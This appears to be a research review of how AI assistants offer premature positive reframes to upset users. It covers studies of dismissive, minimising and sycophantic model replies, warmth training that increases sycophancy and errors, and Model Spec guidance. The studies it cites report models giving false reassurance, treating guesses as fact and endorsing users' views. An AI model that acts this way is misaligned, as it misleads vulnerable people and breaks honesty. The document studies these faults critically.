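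| Forced | The assistant presses the person to accept it | "You need to start seeing this as a gift." | No, the pressure is no better a month later |
| False | It gets the situation wrong | "You'll get it next time," when the company has abolished the post | No |
| Unwanted | The person doesn't want a brighter view | Another silver lining after "please don't try to cheer me up" | Only if they change their mind |

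One sentence can have several of these faults. The cheerful reply to the invented user ("This could turn out to be the best thing for your career!") acknowledges nothing, relies on facts the assistant doesn't have and answers no request, so it is premature in every way the definition allows, and it may well be false too.

Premature and unwanted reframes overlap. A reframe is premature if the user would welcome it later, and simply unwanted if they would never welcome it, however long the assistant waited. An assistant usually can't tell which kind it is dealing with, but it can ask the user in either case.

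### Four hard cases

Suppose the user writes, "I didn't get the promotion. Please just tell me something good about it." They have asked for a reframe, so an assistant that responds with three sentences of sympathy and a question about their feelings is ignoring the request. But the request doesn't give the assistant any new facts. The assistant could say that two years of steady work is hard and that the user did it. If it said that the panel had probably been impressed, it would be making something up, and the user might rely on that when deciding whether to apply again.

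Or the user writes, "Nobody who gets turned down once is ever promoted. My career is over." The first sentence is false as a general claim, and the assistant can say so without knowing anything about the company. It seems right to disagree early here, after briefly acknowledging how bleak things must look. Lepore's challenging listener did something similar. Waiting could also do harm if the user is about to resign because of this belief. But the facts only support correcting the false, gloomy claim. The assistant can safely say "Plenty of people are promoted on a second attempt," but "this will be the making of you" would replace one unsupported prediction with another.

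In fresh grief, by contrast, the facts may be clear. Suppose a user writes that their mother died this morning after a long illness. She is no longer in pain, and the assistant can say how sorry it is before mentioning this. The remark may still be premature, because the user may have no use for it that morning. In the second of Pauw's studies, people who imagined that a friend had died by suicide preferred comfort alone to every reply that added a positive view, including those that comforted first. If the user writes, "At least she isn't suffering any more," the thought is their own, and an assistant that agrees is not reframing anything.

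People can still reverse some setbacks. In the earlier example of a company that allows appeals, "It wasn't meant to be" is premature until somebody has found out whether the user can appeal. "You may be able to appeal" is also a more hopeful way of looking at the refusal, but the assistant should say it promptly, even if the user is still upset, because it tells them about something they can do and gets less useful every day.

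### The argument for holding back

The case against early reframing depends on three claims. People tend to reject an early reframe or take it as a dismissal. Feeling dismissed makes it harder for them to cope. The benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks. If all three hold, an assistant should usually wait, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The claim about rejection fits sadness, anger, low self-esteem and experiences of racism, but it fits worry and regret much less well. It also doesn't fit the people in Batenburg and Das's experiment, who found a stranger's reframe as supportive as comfort. Nils and Rimé's viewers felt no less close to a friend who reframed. Much of the evidence for rejection comes from people imagining a reply, and people may be poor at predicting how they would take a real one. Marigold's real conversations are the main reason to think poor prediction doesn't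 explain all of that evidence.

The claim that a bad reception harms coping is weaker. The invalidation experiments covered only a single session, and a clumsy reframe is usually milder than the open dismissal they tested. Whether people like a reply is also a poor guide to whether it helps them. In Batenburg and Das's data, ratings of the message barely correlated with how people felt afterwards (.09). Marigold's team found no sign that reframing helped people with low self-esteem, but that doesn't show that it hurt them. The best evidence of harm is probably the second study by Caceros and colleagues, in which students expected to brood more, but the replies were imagined and played down racism.

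These studies would also miss the risk, raised earlier, that users who feel brushed off stop telling the assistant about their troubles.

The risk of delaying a reframe depends on how long the assistant waits. Acknowledging the disappointment and asking one question takes perhaps a minute, and the main risk is that the user doesn't reply and misses a reframe that might have helped. Waiting for weeks is riskier. Nils and Rimé's viewers who got empathy and no reframing were still at 7.15 out of 10 two days later. In their review, Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues describe women who told others about a distressing episode, more than half of whom were still talking about it three and six months later. How much the women talked predicted how much they would go on talking, more strongly over the second three months (.61) than the first (.34), while how far they had recovered predicted hardly anything.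 The reviewers attribute this to co-rumination. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that another perspective would have ended the talk, but it is a reason not to assume that endless comfort is safe.

Waiting helps more because the assistant can learn about the situation than because comfort comes first, which had no consistent effect on people's preferences. The assistant doesn't know why the user was turned down, so its reframe is a guess. Asking one question could make that guess worth offering or show that it was wrong. This is a reason to wait briefly even if early reframes do no emotional harm.

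### What a short film can show about a real loss

In Nils and Rimé's study, listeners reframed within minutes of the film, and this helped the viewers. That seems to count against the idea that early reframing is a mistake.

Part of the answer is that the reframing, though early, was mostly not premature. The listeners had instructions to insist that the viewers' emotions were "completely normal and legitimate", and they asked what the film had shown and how the viewers felt. They also had specific facts about what had happened since, which the viewers probably didn't know. An assistant that opens with "this could be the best thing for your career" has not validated the user's emotions, asked what happened or how the user feels, or offered any such facts.

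That answer makes the experiment compatible with the definition, but the experiment still isn't evidence that the definition picks out the harmful cases. Testing that would mean comparing the same reframe with and without the acknowledgement and the facts, which Nils and Rimé didn't do. Their results are also a problem for the view that a reframe needs warmth to work, because the viewers who were least upset after the second viewing, at 5.30, had listeners who reframed without showing empathy. Batenburg and Das's message was premature, at least as far as the facts go, because nobody had read the stories it replied to, but it still made people feel better for the moment.

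The other part of the answer is that viewers could leave the film behind, as with the laboratory pictures discussed earlier, whereas the user who missed the promotion has to go back to the office. The film also didn't require viewers to give up a goal of their own, and Rimé and his co-authors think that having to give up a goal is what makes people unready for a new perspective. Finally, the reframing was about the world rather than the viewer, and it is probably easier to accept that the cattle markets have closed than that one's own two years were well spent.

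Nils and Rimé call their reliance on artificial emotions a limitation. They suggest that after real events, comfort may be best at first and reframing more useful later, but they did not test that timing.

Because Nils and Rimé assigned the listeners' roles at random, there is good reason to think that a new interpretation changed how viewers reacted to the same film material two days later, and that feeling comforted was not enough to do so. There is no obvious reason why this should be true only of films. But a film experiment can't show how soon people can take in a new interpretation of their own misfortune, or how long its effect lasts.

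Research on real disasters offers little direct evidence about early reframing. In psychological debriefing, groups of survivors describe what they went through in detail soon afterwards, with the aim of preventing post-traumatic stress. Rimé, Paez and colleagues report that reviews of controlled trials found no reduction in symptoms, and that some studies found harm, although survivors generally called the sessions useful. But debriefing consists largely of telling the story, so its failure is better evidence about early talking than about early reframing. Batenburg and Das tested reframing on real events but did no follow-up. Nils and Rimé included a follow-up, but their study did not involve a real event.

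## How often language models reframe too early

No published study appears to have counted how often language models offer a positive reframe too early. Researchers have counted related behaviors, such as dismissive cheerfulness, new interpretations of any kind, and advice that comes before questions. Together, their results suggest that models usually mention the user's feelings first, but often go on to interpret or advise without learning much about the situation.

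### Misplaced positivity in replies to Reddit posts

Almajed and ALdayel (2026), in *Incongruent Positivity*, came closest to measuring the problem. They collected 745 posts from Reddit, each with the highest-ranked reply from another user, and had the language model Llama 3.2 1B answer the same posts. They classed the 379 posts from forums about grief and stress as severe and the 366 from two advice forums as mild.

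Two trained annotators labelled every reply. A dismissive reply brushes the concern aside, as in "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on." A minimising reply plays the feelings down with generic or oversimplified advice, such as telling a burnt-out student to drink more water. An unrealistic reply offers something detached from the person's circumstances, such as a promise that everything will work out if they believe in themselves. These are the results, in per cent:

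| Label | People, mild posts | Model, mild posts | People, severe posts | Model, severe posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Minimising | 56.8 | 19.4 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| Unrealistic | 20.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| None of these | 11.2 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 51.0 |

(A reply could get more than one label, and the percentages appear to be shares of all the labels given.)

The percentages come from the paper's bar chart because its discussion assigns some of them to the wrong group. For example, the discussion says that only 20.0% of the model's replies to severe posts had none of the three faults, but with that figure the shares for that group would add up to about 69%. In the chart, the shares for each group add up to 100%, and the statistical tests in the appendix agree with the chart.

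With the correction, the results only partly support Almajed and ALdayel's conclusion that language models are more prone to misplaced positivity than people, especially when the stakes are high. On severe posts, the model was dismissive about twice as often as people were. But on mild posts, about three quarters of the model's labels were clean, compared with about one in nine for people. A missed promotion would probably count as mild in this scheme.

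Even the result for severe posts is uncertain. The annotators agreed well on mild posts, with an average kappa of 0.88, but poorly on severe ones, where it was 0.31 overall and 0.28 for the model's replies alone. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.) The gap between 15.4% and 7.0% comes to about 30 replies, so with agreement this low, other annotators could easily have found a different gap.

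The comparison used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model far weaker than those behind the popular assistants, so the assistants may not share its faults. The human replies were those ranked highest by Reddit users, who may well prefer blunt or funny answers to comforting ones. The comparison also labeled posts "severe" based on their forum, not their content, so a student complaining about homework on the stress forum would count as severe.

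Almajed and ALdayel also recorded whether each reply used growth, impermanence, optimism or thankfulness, which are four of the six forms of positive reframing that Ziems and colleagues listed. Their chart gives each form as a share of the whole dataset, so the rates for each group here are calculated from those shares. On mild posts, about four in five of the labels for the model's replies were for one of these forms, mostly impermanence ("this will pass"), compared with about one in five for people's replies. On severe posts, the rate was about one in five for both.

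The model reframed most often on the posts where annotators found the fewest problems with its replies. On severe posts, nearly half the labels annotators gave its replies were for misplaced positivity, but only a fifth were for any positive reframe, so many of the replies that belittled someone's feelings can't have done it by reframing. The annotators agreed poorly about reframing on these posts (0.22 for the model's replies), so the exact figures are not very reliable. But they are a good reason not to treat the share of dismissive replies as a rate of premature reframing.

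The annotators also picked the reply in each pair that gave more emotional relief. The discussion's figures for severe posts again don't add up to 100%. On the most likely reading of the chart, the model's reply won 65.8% of the comparisons on mild posts and the human reply won 1.6%, while on severe posts the human reply won 50.1% and the model's won 33.8%. The people who wrote the posts did not make these judgements.

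### A classifier that can't yet do the counting

Annotators are slow and expensive, so Almajed and ALdayel tried to automate the labelling. They trained two existing text-reading models, DeBERTa and MentalBERT, on 80% of their data and tested them on the rest. Each model estimates the probability that a reply deserves each label. The combined classifier averages the two estimates and assigns the label if the average passes a threshold, which they tuned separately for each label.

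The classifier scored a macro F1 of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for always guessing the most common label. For each label, F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it catches. Macro F1 is the average across labels, with each label counting equally, however rare it is.

The classifier still makes too many mistakes to estimate a rate. It missed 60% of the dismissive replies and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Suppose it checked 1,000 replies, of which 154 were dismissive, the same proportion as in the model's replies to severe posts. It would catch about 62 of them and wrongly flag about 139 others, so fewer than a third of the replies it flagged would be dismissive. It did worse on minimising, wrongly flagging 89% of the replies that weren't minimising at all. Almajed and ALdayel nevertheless relied on this classifier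 to judge whether further training reduced the problem.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing in a newer model

Chi and colleagues studied a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums, and left out any post that used the words "vent" or "advice", so the model had to infer what the person wanted. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

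Two other language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, judged the replies on nine behaviours. For each behaviour, the judge decided whether it was present and then rated its strength from 1 to 4. Chi and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which groups variables that tend to rise and fall together. The behaviours fell into three groups of three, which became the scores for soothing, reframing and endorsing.

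| Score | Behaviours | How many replies contained each behaviour | Agreement between two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Acknowledging feelings, calming, affirming the person's worth | 80–93% | .80 |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disagreeing about blame | 68–85% | .69 |
| Endorse | Treating guesses about motives or the future as fact, agreeing about blame, intensifying the emotion | 19–40% | .40 |

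The middle row is not a rate of positive reframing, since none of the three behaviours in it has to be positive. For instance, one of the rubric's examples of disagreeing about blame is a criticism that the user seems to have "a pattern of expecting people to read your mind".

The rubric also counts some positive reframes as soothing. Its example of skilful calming includes the assurance that the feeling "will pass", which is a reframe of the type Ziems and colleagues call impermanence. Praise for somebody's strengths, which they call self-affirmation, counts as affirming worth. The true rate of positive reframing could therefore be higher or lower than the Reframe figures.

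The scores also don't reflect timing. The judges had to score the strongest example of a behaviour anywhere in the reply and describe what the reply did, without considering whether it suited the situation. If the cheerful reply to the missed promotion had ended with "but I understand why it hurts", it would have scored the same as a reply that put the sympathy first.

At least 80% of the replies referred to the person's emotional state, so at most a fifth can have made the crudest kind of premature reframe, which offers a new interpretation without mentioning feelings at all. This is only mildly reassuring, because the judges counted any reference to the person's feelings. The rubric's lowest-scoring example, "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal", mentions the feeling in order to dismiss it.

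### How often the model took the user's side

Endorsement was less common than soothing or reframing, but the most common of its three behaviours still appeared in 40% of replies. If the judges applied the labels as intended, at least that many replies endorsed the user's account in some way. Some of these cases were probably harmless. In the sample answer that Chi and colleagues gave the judges, a reply that only repeats the user's view back to them ("so it felt deliberate") counts as endorsing an interpretation at the lowest strength.

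The friend and therapist instructions, each only two sentences long, changed how much the model soothed, endorsed and reframed. Both made it more soothing than it was with no instruction, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The friend instruction also made it endorse more (+0.21) and reframe slightly less (−0.08), while the therapist instruction made it endorse less (−0.10) and reframe more (+0.22). The extra endorsement was mostly agreement about other people's motives and about blame. The share of replies that treated a guess about motives or the future as fact was 13 percentage points higher with the friend instruction than with the therapist instruction. The friend replies were no more likely to intensify the emotion, so those that treated guesses as fact would not necessarily have sounded heated.

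So a model has no single rate of reframing or endorsement. A user who has told an assistant to act like a best friend is more likely to hear that their boss never valued them, while one who has asked for a therapist is more likely to get a new way of looking at the refusal. The kind of message matters too. Posts from venting forums drew more soothing than posts from advice forums (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsement (by 0.31). The difference in endorsement was still 0.23 after Chi and colleagues controlled for length, topic, conflict and negative emotion. People who vent are presumably the least likely to have asked for a second opinion on their story.

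Language models did all the scoring, so Chi and colleagues checked the models' scores against those of two clinically trained annotators, who scored 60 of the replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. The models agreed fairly well with the average of the two annotators (kappas from .63 to .72). The annotators agreed well with each other about soothing but much less about endorsement (kappa .40, plausible range .04 to .64). The sample was small, but if two trained people often disagree about whether a reply takes the user's side, the endorsement rates are the least certain numbers in the study.

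The differences between the friend and the therapist are more reliable than the rates themselves. They appeared in each judge's ratings separately, and most were in the same direction in an earlier round that used GPT-5.3 and differently worded instructions.

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes fail to take a side when they should. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from four fairly small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with the replies that communities scored highest on 11,565 posts. In one post, the writer's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top community reply called this "textbook abuse" and told her to leave. The model's reply asked whether she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

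The models in that study were also far more positive in tone than the community, with an average sentiment score of 0.84 against 0.13. These scores don't measure how often the models reframed either, because sentiment programs rate sentences such as "your feelings are absolutely valid" as positive even though they reframe nothing. But the example shows that a gentle, even-handed reply can play down a real danger. An assistant trained never to endorse anything could make this mistake more often.

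### Acknowledgement first, questions rarely

Only studies that label the parts of a reply can show what order they come in. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled the parts of supportive replies using ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and reappraisal, and recorded their order. They analysed 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. The newest models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, all older than GPT-5.6.

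Most of the models' replies followed the same template. It opens by paraphrasing what the person wrote and validating the feeling, sometimes after an "I'm so sorry", and then gives advice and information. Reappraisal comes after the advice, in the same part of the template as further validation, sympathy and encouragement, and the reply may then return to advice. The full template fitted 83% to 90% of replies from the three models in the first study and 60% to 83% in the second, which used different posts and newer models. It fitted 40% of replies from hired respondents with a psychology background and only 6% of popular replies on Reddit.

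In one example, GPT-4 Turbo replied to a user who had described rage at a video game so intense that it led to self-harm. The model said it was sorry, restated the problem, called the passion for the game understandable and then listed six pieces of advice. The fourth included the reframe that it's just a game and losing is part of learning. The model had acknowledged the feeling by then, but it had asked no questions and had no information about what losing meant to this person.

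None of the models asked questions often. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo asked one in 5.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen2.5 in 0.9%, although almost all their replies gave advice (89% to 99%). The newer models gave advice less often (55% to 81%). So when these models reframed early, they had usually acknowledged the poster's feelings but not learned the facts. The lack of questions may partly reflect the task, because a model that writes a single reply to a forum post will never see the answer and so has less reason to ask.

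*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) reports on conversations between four models and simulated people in distress. GPT-4.1 played seven characters who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and who had nobody to support them. Each character talked to each of the four models for up to ten turns a side. GPT-5.4 then counted several kinds of unhelpful behaviour in the 28 conversations.

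The judge never once found a model rushing past an emotional disclosure without acknowledging it. What it did find was premature problem-solving, which means offering solutions or plans before exploring the situation:

| Model | Premature problem-solving, per conversation | False reassurance, per conversation | Words from the model for each word from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.84 |
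| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.88 |
| Mistral Medium | 4.29 | 0.14 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 1.79 |

False reassurance, early or generic comfort that dismisses the person's concerns, is the closest category here to a premature positive reframe. The averages imply 3 instances in total, compared with 47 of premature problem-solving. Mistral Medium accounted for 30 of those 47. The judge coded it as asking questions in only two of its seven conversations, while the other three models asked questions in every conversation.

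Fonseca and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, and its scope is narrow. All the characters faced the same crisis, a dementia diagnosis, which leaves little to be cheerful about. A model that avoids positive reframing there might still tell someone who missed a promotion that it's a blessing in disguise. Nobody checked the single judge's assessments against those of human experts, either. But the result does fit the order that Gueorguieva and colleagues found, with acknowledgement first and solutions soon after.

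Experts raised the same complaint in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), which looks at how models respond when the relationship between a client and whoever is helping them has gone wrong. Their most common concern was that the models moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. They also noticed that a model often assumed what the client felt instead of asking, so even its validation could be "really off", as one expert put it. The study gives no rate for either fault, but it shows that a model can acknowledge a client's feelings at the right point in a reply and still misunderstand them.

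Advice such as "Ask the panel for feedback" differs from reframing because it doesn't reinterpret the refusal. Early advice is still relevant because it shows the same lack of information. Without getting the reason for the refusal from the user, a model is as poorly equipped to interpret it as to advise on what to do next.

### How to compute a rate of premature reframing

A direct measurement would start with replies that contain a positive reframe and count those that lack acknowledgement, enough facts or readiness. The rate is then

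premature reframes ÷ all positive reframes.

Dividing by all replies instead gives an equally useful number. A model that reframes once in a hundred replies, always badly, has a rate of 100% by the formula but affects few people. Adding up the separate failures would overcount bad replies, because one reply can fail in several ways, as the cheerful reply to the missed promotion does.

Acknowledgement is the easiest part to score. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how models respond to people with delusions or in distress, already uses an AI judge to check whether a reply reflects the user's emotional language before moving to any next step. A researcher could change "any next step" to "a more favourable interpretation". Large-scale scoring also looks feasible. *HEART* (2026) used a language model to label the support strategies in short replies, and in a check of 300 replies, the labels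 were close enough to human ones to support overall comparisons.

Judging the facts takes more work because the judge would have to list what each reframe assumes and look for support in what the user has written. The results would depend heavily on how much detail the messages give. People who post on Reddit often explain themselves at length, whereas the invented user wrote three short statements, so a test on Reddit posts could make a model look better informed than it usually is.

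When the text contains no sign of whether the user is ready for a reframe, researchers can report a range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 replies contain a positive reframe, and that 300 of these lack either acknowledgement or facts. Those 300 are premature whatever the user wanted. Of the other 300 users, 60 had asked for another way to look at things, 40 had made it clear they weren't ready, and 200 gave no sign. If all 200 were ready, 340 of the 600 reframes are premature, or 57%. If none were, 540 are premature, or 90%. To narrow that range, researchers would have to ask users whether they wanted a different view of what had happened, preferably before they saw a reply.

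## Training pressures that could produce early reframing

If assistants do reframe too early, several features of their training could be responsible. Raters may prefer cheerful replies, the sample conversations used in training may contain many of them, or training for warmth may also produce cheerfulness. The habit of answering everything in one message could also contribute, as could the rules developers write for their models. Researchers have run experiments on some of these pressures, but none measured premature reframing itself, so using the results to explain it requires a further inference.

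### Raters who judge somebody else's bad news

Raters in preference training are often judging replies to someone else's problem, so they don't feel brushed off by a cheerful reply even if the user would. To them, a reply that offers a silver lining may look more helpful.

Chi and colleagues tested how much outside raters notice. They showed each of 94 American adults one Reddit post and three replies by GPT-5.6 Luna, one with no special instruction, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The raters didn't know that a model had written them. They marked which of the nine supportive behaviours each reply contained, and about three people rated each reply. Chi and colleagues then compared the majority view with the cases on which two clinically trained annotators had agreed:

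| Type of behaviour | Raters noticed it when it was there | Raters saw none when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

The 60% comes from only 30 cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Individual raters also agreed poorly with each other, especially about endorsement (.08, where 1 is perfect agreement).

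The raters found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 2.73 with no instruction, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Yet the therapist replies reframed more and endorsed less than the friend replies. The raters did notice some differences, since they correctly guessed which role the model was playing 48% of the time, against 33% by chance.

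This is better at explaining how early reframing could survive preference training than how it gets started. Raters who miss a third of the reframes can't penalise them consistently. But they gave the replies with the most reframing no higher marks, so the study contains no sign that they reward it. The data do leave room for a slight preference between the two roles, and training can build on a slight preference over many rounds. If there is one, it probably favours the friend, and so endorsement. (Reframing here still includes psychological explanation and pushback about blame, so raters could like silver linings in particular without it showing.)

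Almajed and ALdayel's data weakly suggest that outsiders like positive reframes. Annotators usually preferred the replies of the study's small model on mild posts, where it reframed far more than people did, but not on severe posts, where it reframed no more than people did. However, most of the labels on the human replies to mild posts were for minimising, so almost any polite alternative would have looked good.

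In Pauw's studies, people who imagined telling a friend bad news ranked purely positive replies last. Raters with the same preferences might teach a model to offer some sympathy before the reframe, but not to omit the reframe. That would fit the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found, but none of these studies involved training a model on raters' choices, so the evidence is not causal.

### Sample replies that a model copies

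Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good replies before they start preference training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". If the ideal responses to bad news include silver linings, the model will learn to supply them. Responses written by existing models could also pass this habit on to a new model, even if no human rater ever liked it.

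Public datasets for emotional support would teach models different timing. Almajed and ALdayel describe a 2021 dataset by Liu and colleagues in which trained supporters talk with people seeking help over several turns. The dataset labels the supporters' strategies, such as reflection, affirmation and suggestion, so that a model can learn the procedure of giving support as well as the tone. A model that learned this well should spread the support over several turns. But if it had to fit the whole procedure into one message, it might move from sympathy to suggestions within a paragraph.

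The positive-reframing dataset by Ziems and colleagues pairs complaints with more positive versions of them, with no questions in between. This resembles premature reframing, but the dataset was not meant to teach conversation. Crowd workers rewrote tweets from the original writer's point of view rather than replying to the writer. A developer who used such data to teach an assistant how to comfort people would be training it on the wrong task.

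There is no public evidence that either dataset shaped the popular assistants. OpenAI's account doesn't list the sample replies, and a few thousand rewritten tweets would be a very small part of any large model's training data.

Models also learn from ordinary human writing, which is full of people telling each other to look on the bright side. Copying people can't be the whole explanation, though, at least for the model that Almajed and ALdayel tested, since it reframed so much more than people did on mild posts. Either it learned the habit from some other kind of text or a later stage of training strengthened it. (Top-ranked Reddit replies may not be typical of the text it learned from.)

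Almajed and ALdayel also experimented with training data. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, each on 1,047 pairs of a message from someone seeking help and a supporter's reply. In one version the supporters' replies showed little or no emotion, and in the other they showed moderate or strong emotion. The tuned models then answered the Reddit posts.

Models that learned from emotional replies minimised problems more often than those that learned from unemotional ones. Based on automatic labels, the rate of minimising was 62.1% for Mistral on mild posts and 53.4% for Llama on severe posts. With the unemotional replies, 58.4% of Mistral's labels on mild posts and 54.2% of Llama's on severe posts indicated no fault. Dismissive and unrealistic replies stayed below 5% throughout. Almajed and ALdayel suggest that emotional examples teach a model to offer generalised affirmation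 and surface-level reassurance, which can play down a problem.

The experiment has a causal design, because the researchers chose what each model learned from. But the labels came from their classifier, which wrongly flagged most of the replies that weren't minimising. If it tended to mistake warm wording for minimising, it would produce this result even if the training had no effect on minimising. The two sets of training examples may also have differed in length or subject, not just emotion. And minimising someone's feelings isn't the same as reframing, so even perfect labels wouldn't directly show that the training causes reframing.

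### Training for warmth

Developers say they want warm assistants. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) quotes OpenAI's aim of making models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's aim of a "warm relationship" with users. The researchers expected training for warmth to have side effects. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so in human writing, warm language probably often occurs alongside a reluctance to contradict anyone. A model that learns to use warm language could also learn this reluctance. It might learn to offer unfounded silver linings in the same way, since "this could be the best thing for your career" is often a kind of white lie.

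Ibrahim and colleagues took language models' replies from real conversations with people and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Then they tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, using questions with checkable answers.

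The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Anger and happiness didn't clearly change the gap. Warmth therefore reduced accuracy most for sad users, who are also the most likely to get a premature reframe.

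To check whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. These models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Most of the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't just become less capable. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth, but this is still the best causal evidence for any of the candidate explanations.

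This evidence concerns factual errors and agreement, however, and nobody counted reframes. The warm models were more likely to agree with what a sad user already believed, but the beliefs tested were about things like the shape of the Earth, so the result may not mean that warm models reframe less. Agreeing with a sad user about such things isn't unkind, but agreeing with "I'm a fool" is cruel. A warm model might well contradict the user who missed the promotion, and do it with a comforting guess because it has no facts to offer.

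Chi and colleagues found that replies that soothed more also tended to reframe more, with a correlation of .31. Reply length may explain some of this correlation, since long replies have room for both. When they asked the model to act as a close friend, it soothed more but reframed slightly less, so a warmer model doesn't always reframe more.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the models by example, without a reward. Their experiment shows what can happen when developers train for warmth, but it doesn't show that raters or reward models prefer warm or positive replies. To test that, a researcher could give a reward model many pairs of supportive replies that differ only in one reframing sentence and compare the scores. No one appears to have published such a comparison for premature reframing, or a count of how often the same model does it before and after preference training.

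### Having to be useful in one reply

When raters compare single replies, a reply that only asks a question is at a disadvantage. "What did they tell you about the decision?" may be the best reply, but its value depends on a second reply that the rater never sees, while a cheerful reply looks complete. Over many such comparisons, a model could learn to put everything it has to offer into its first message, including an interpretation of events it knows almost nothing about.

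The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains advice that could have a similar effect. OpenAI writes that the assistant "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous. This is sensible when someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, because the assistant can assume they mean Rochester, New York, and let them correct it. It works less well when someone is upset, because a mistaken first attempt may itself hurt them.

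OpenAI wants the assistant to sometimes ask for details instead of guessing. In one of its examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, and the approved reply asks about the tone and any special memories. OpenAI rejects a reply that writes the card straight away, because a generic card wouldn't advance the conversation. Calling the lost promotion a fresh start is a generic reply too. In another example, a user says they are a bit sad, and the approved reply offers sympathy, asks whether they want to talk about it and suggests a distraction, without reframing anything.

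The previous section's results on how often models ask questions fit this explanation. Models rarely asked questions in single replies to forum posts, whereas most of the models in Fonseca and colleagues' longer conversations asked them every time. But these were different models answering different people, so the difference may have other causes.

Pressure to be useful within one reply would also explain why the most common fault in Fonseca and colleagues' conversations was offering solutions too soon, while false reassurance was rare. That pressure would encourage early advice as well as early reframing, whereas training that mainly rewarded cheerfulness would not particularly encourage a model to list six things to do. There appears to be no experiment that tests this explanation for emotional support, so it is still conjecture.

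### Published rules and safety training

OpenAI says that agreement with the Model Spec is one of the things it considers when choosing what to reward in training. The Spec's rules could therefore affect how an assistant comforts people, even if no rater prefers positive reframing.

Some guidelines encourage a light tone. Under the heading "Be warm", OpenAI writes that the assistant "aims to leave users feeling energized, inspired, and maybe even smiling", though it says that helping them feel truly heard is one way to do this. In the first example, a teenager complains that their parents grounded them for coming home fifteen minutes late. The approved reply agrees that this feels harsh, then adds that such a story "tends to become a funny footnote later" before asking how to make the time indoors more bearable.

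The second sentence of the first reply is a positive reframe, of the kind Ziems and colleagues call impermanence. It is acceptable here because the assistant has acknowledged the annoyance, admits that the thought may not help, and needs to know little about the teenager to say that many people have a story like this. But the assistant doesn't know whether the teenager wants to hear it, or whether being grounded is part of something worse at home. A model that learned the pattern from this example and applied it to the missed promotion would be reframing too early.

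Other examples in the same document discourage excessive positivity. For a user who dreads Monday, OpenAI approves a reply that suggests a small thing to look forward to and rejects one that says "You've totally got this" as hyperbolic. For a user whose father died last year and whose friends seem tired of hearing about it, the approved reply says that grief often lasts longer than people expect, suggests a support group, a journal or planting a tree in the father's memory, and offers to listen. This reply offers no silver lining, but it still gives advice before asking any question.

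An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule called "Be rationally optimistic". According to *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their developers' published rules, this rule "doesn't mandate that the assistant put a cheerful spin on things". In one test, a user who kept failing had drafted a social media post asking for encouragement before final exams, and asked the model for a comment on it that guaranteed success as long as they stayed hopeful. The model wrote that "success is bound to come your way". This is false hope given on request, not a premature reframe, but it shows that a rule against empty cheerfulness doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its models closer to.

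Safety training may have a less obvious effect on early reframing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 revision of the rules on mental health calls for "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". In August 2026, OpenAI again revised the document that contains these rules, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

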